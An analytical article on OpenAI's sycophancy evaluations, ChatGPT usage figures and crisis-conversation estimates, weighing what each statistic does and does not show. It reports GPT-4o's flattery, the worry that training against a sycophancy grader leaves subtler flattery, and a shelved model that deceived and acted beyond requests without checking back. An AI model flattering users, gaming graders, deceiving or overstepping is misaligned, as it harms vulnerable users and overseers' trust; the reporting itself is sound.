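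When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published at least some of the sycophancy measurements missing from the postmortem. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

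The offline results agree with those from real traffic, which suggests that an offline test can track sycophancy reasonably well. But OpenAI gave only the relative change in real traffic, so the actual rate is unknown. The company also doesn't explain how much the scoring used in training differs from the scoring used in evaluation. If they are similar, the model may have learned to avoid what the grader scores as flattery while keeping subtler kinds. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz thought the default model's sycophancy had changed but "still isn't great".

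OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but many users liked the old model, and OpenAI brought it back within days after an outcry. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI remained under pressure to please users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

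OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to software developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that feedback from people who missed its warmth had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This accommodates different tastes, but it also lets the people most drawn to a flattering chatbot make ChatGPT more like one.

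OpenAI's most important promise in the postmortem was to treat behavioral faults, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion or mania, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. To keep the promise, the company must also be willing to hold back a model that fails such tests.

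In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up what it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

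This is good evidence that OpenAI will now block a launch over a model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would block one over flattery, because deception and unauthorized actions can alarm customers as well as safety staff. In April 2025, customers in the A/B test liked the update, and only OpenAI's own testers had doubts.

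## How many conversations are personal, and how many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI did not say in its postmortem how many people the April update affected. In September and October 2025, it published figures on personal use and on mental health crises among users. People on both sides of the argument about harm cite these figures, sometimes as evidence for things they don't measure.

### Sorting messages by topic

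*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a random sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. The sample held 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI's announcement gives the size as 1.5 million conversations, but that figure probably counts messages.

GPT-5 assigned each message to exactly one of 24 topics and could use the ten messages before it as context. The researchers chose this limit as a compromise, because a single message often makes little sense alone, but some people continue one conversation indefinitely and switch between subjects.

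The researchers checked the labels against human judgments of messages from WildChat, the public collection of conversations. This check is weaker for rare topics. If 2% of messages concern feelings or relationships, a random set of 500 contains only about ten such messages. WildChat's users may also have held back because they knew strangers could read what they wrote.

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up nearly 80% of use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. In a separate classification by intent, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing".

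Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Of those messages, 1.9% is about 340 million a week. The number of people who sent them depends on how many each person sent. If each sent ten a week, that would be 34 million people, or about one user in 20, and if each sent 50, it would be 7 million, or about one in 100.

### What counts as personal

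OpenAI later published the classifier's full instructions, which include sample messages for every topic. They show how narrow the 1.9% category is.

| Sample message | Topic |
|---|---|
| "Im feeling worried." | Relationships and personal reflection |
| "Give me tips for reducing stress." | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" | Greetings and chitchat |
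| "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." | Games and role play |
| "Compose an apology email to my boss." | Personal writing or communication |

The true share of emotional support could be higher or lower than 1.9%. If a lonely person told ChatGPT about their day every evening, most of those messages would count as small talk and be left out of the figure. The 1.9% also includes questions that aren't requests for emotional support, such as what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary.

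"Expressing" is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement describes it as usually involving reflection, exploration and play, but the classifier's instructions define it as any message that neither asks for information nor requests a task, so a plain "thanks" would qualify. A message asking what to do about an angry wife would probably count as "asking" instead.

The bigger limitation is that these classifiers record the topic of a message, not what happened to the user. A worried message gets the same label whether ChatGPT answers it well or feeds a delusion. The classifier might have labeled much of Allan Brooks's conversation about his formula as calculation or tutoring.

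### Is therapy a leading use of AI?

David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the paper, used the 1.9% figure to rebut a *Harvard Business Review* article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article was based on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora. Deming's evidence is better because people tend to post about uses that are striking or important to them, and few would post about having ChatGPT shorten an email.

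A small share of messages can still come from millions of people. The 1.9% and 0.4% therefore don't support the conclusion of United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which cites them to dismiss as a myth the idea that AI is "becoming our therapist and companion". OpenAI called both self-expression and coding "niche" activities, but programming's 4.2% share of messages doesn't mean that ChatGPT hardly matters to programmers.

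### The internal estimate of 15%

On November 29, 2026, Kashmir Hill reported a much larger estimate in the *New York Times* article "A.I. Is His Wingman". An OpenAI employee had given the newspaper an internal document estimating that users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and that nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the article and notes that OpenAI has not published the figure.

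The figures for personal use, 1.9% and then 15% about a year and a half later, can't be compared directly because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of conversations. They could differ this much even if nobody's behavior had changed. For example, if 7 of every 100 conversations involve an interpersonal problem, every conversation has ten messages, and three messages in each of those seven conversations are about the problem, then interpersonal problems appear in 7% of conversations but 2.1% of messages.

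The categories differ too. "Life advice" presumably covers careers, money and health as well as relationships, although OpenAI has not released its definition. The *Times* article describes a hedge fund worker who uses chatbots to polish his dating profile, interpret messages from dates and draft appeals after a dating app banned him. The 2025 classifier would probably have labeled the profile as editing and the appeals as personal writing, so only some of his use would have counted toward the 1.9%.

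Studies that apply one method over time give better evidence of growth. OpenAI now publishes monthly topic data, called Signals, using the same prompts as the 2025 paper. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the October 2026 release. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Practical guidance, which includes health questions and how-to advice, rose only from 26.1% to 28.1%. Signals combines relationships with small talk and role play in one broad category, so it can't be used to update the 1.9% figure.

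Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, found a sharper change. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to provide their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. The share classified as "expressing" grew from a few percent to about a fifth in each country over three years. Among 449 long-term users, the share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of them, so changes in who uses ChatGPT don't explain the growth.

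These results can't be compared with the 11% in the 2025 paper either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labeled whole conversations, and they defined "expressing" as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. Their participants do small online jobs for pay, and two-thirds are men. But since the method stayed the same, the increase within this group is probably real.

One of the researchers also read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all included a request as well as emotional expression. For example, a Nigerian user asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. A classifier that must choose one topic will label many such messages as practical. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that safety tests that treat emotional support and practical tasks as separate will miss the typical conversation in these countries.

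Harm depends less on how much life advice ChatGPT gives than on how good it is. According to Faisal, OpenAI's model behavior team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that the chatbot could escalate a user's emotions, start analyzing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?" This review is more direct evidence of a problem than any count of conversation topics, though the available accounts don't include how often the team saw these faults. OpenAI told the *Times* that it is working with mental health experts on a test of how new models handle difficult relationship questions.

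### The October 2025 crisis estimates

The October estimates concern much rarer conversations. The head counts in the table are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
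| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The total is between 1.2 million people (if the groups overlap as much as possible) and about 3 million (if they don't overlap at all).

For suicide, OpenAI counted users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but its share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The 0.07% refers to mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal, so that figure might not include someone like Brooks.

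OpenAI did not give the precision or recall of its classifiers. If they wrongly flagged 0.05% of unaffected users, false alarms would make up most of the 0.07%. The flags also seem to rest on little text. If OpenAI counted messages in the same way as the September paper, users flagged for psychosis or mania averaged between two and six flagged messages that week. A novelist drafting a paranoid character could trigger that many. The figures also leave out people in crisis who never mention it to ChatGPT.

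The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in distress. To find out whether ChatGPT makes crises more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

### How much the replies improved

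OpenAI published the estimates to accompany a GPT-5 update released on October 3. The company said the update had cut undesired replies by 65 to 80%, counting a reply as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations. It offered three kinds of evidence for this claim.

| | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Compliant replies on hard tests, August → October | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
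|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

The live traffic results come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave only the relative drops. Suppose ChatGPT sends a million replies a week in one of these kinds of conversation. If 20% of them used to fall short, a 65% drop would cut the number of bad replies from 200,000 to 70,000. If 2% did, the same drop would cut it from 20,000 to 7,000. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many bad replies remain. They also can't tell how bad those replies are, because one that leaves out a recommended step and one that encourages a delusion may both count as falling short.

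The test scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI explains in the system card addendum that it built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled poorly, which gives the next model an advantage. If two equally good models each failed a random 20% of prompts, and the developers kept only the prompts the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second 80%. This effect can't explain the whole improvement, because undesired replies also fell in live traffic. But on two older self-harm tests, failures fell by less than half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%.

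The clinicians' ratings also show a smaller improvement than the headline figure. They compare the October model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the numbers can't be compared directly. OpenAI describes the raters as independent, but they came from a network of clinicians that also wrote ideal responses for the company.

Clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of replies, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two raters who each marked half the replies as desirable at random would agree 50% of the time, and if each marked 80% as desirable, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report which case is closer to the actual ratings. Random disagreement between raters tends to hide a difference between models rather than create one, so it isn't a reason to doubt that the replies improved. A drop of roughly half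 in undesirable replies is well supported, and a drop of 65 to 80% is plausible.

OpenAI also tested long conversations, where its safeguards had been less reliable. On a new set of these conversations, chosen because the models were likely to fail, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. This is encouraging, but OpenAI showed detailed results only for requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, which are easier to recognize than a delusion that grows over weeks.

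### Rare, or more than a million people

OpenAI's post calls these conversations "extremely rare" and gives the drop of 65 to 80% in its opening summary, while critics tend to quote the number of people instead. Both descriptions are accurate. Most people who use ChatGPT in a given week show no such signs, but enough do that even a small failure rate affects many people. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning in a week and ChatGPT responds badly to 1% of them, that is 12,000 people.

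Neither number can resolve a dispute about an individual case, such as the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, where the two sides argue about what ChatGPT said to one teenager. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A lawyer for the family says it "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either account against them.

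Outside researchers Roy Chowdhury and Garimella similarly object that AI companies release only summary usage statistics that nobody else can re-analyze, so they collected chat histories directly from users. This approach works for studying common kinds of use. But if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 1,252 people would include about one of them, far too few to measure how common such crises are.

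OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable. It can now publish figures regularly. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers every month from July 2024 to September 2026, but it reports on topics, work and demographics and doesn't measure crisis or emotional reliance. It also excludes users under 18, such as Raine. Each month's figures are now based on a million messages. If the October 2025 rate still held, about 100 of those messages would show signs of psychosis or mania, enough to estimate their share to within about 20%, before allowing for classifier errors.
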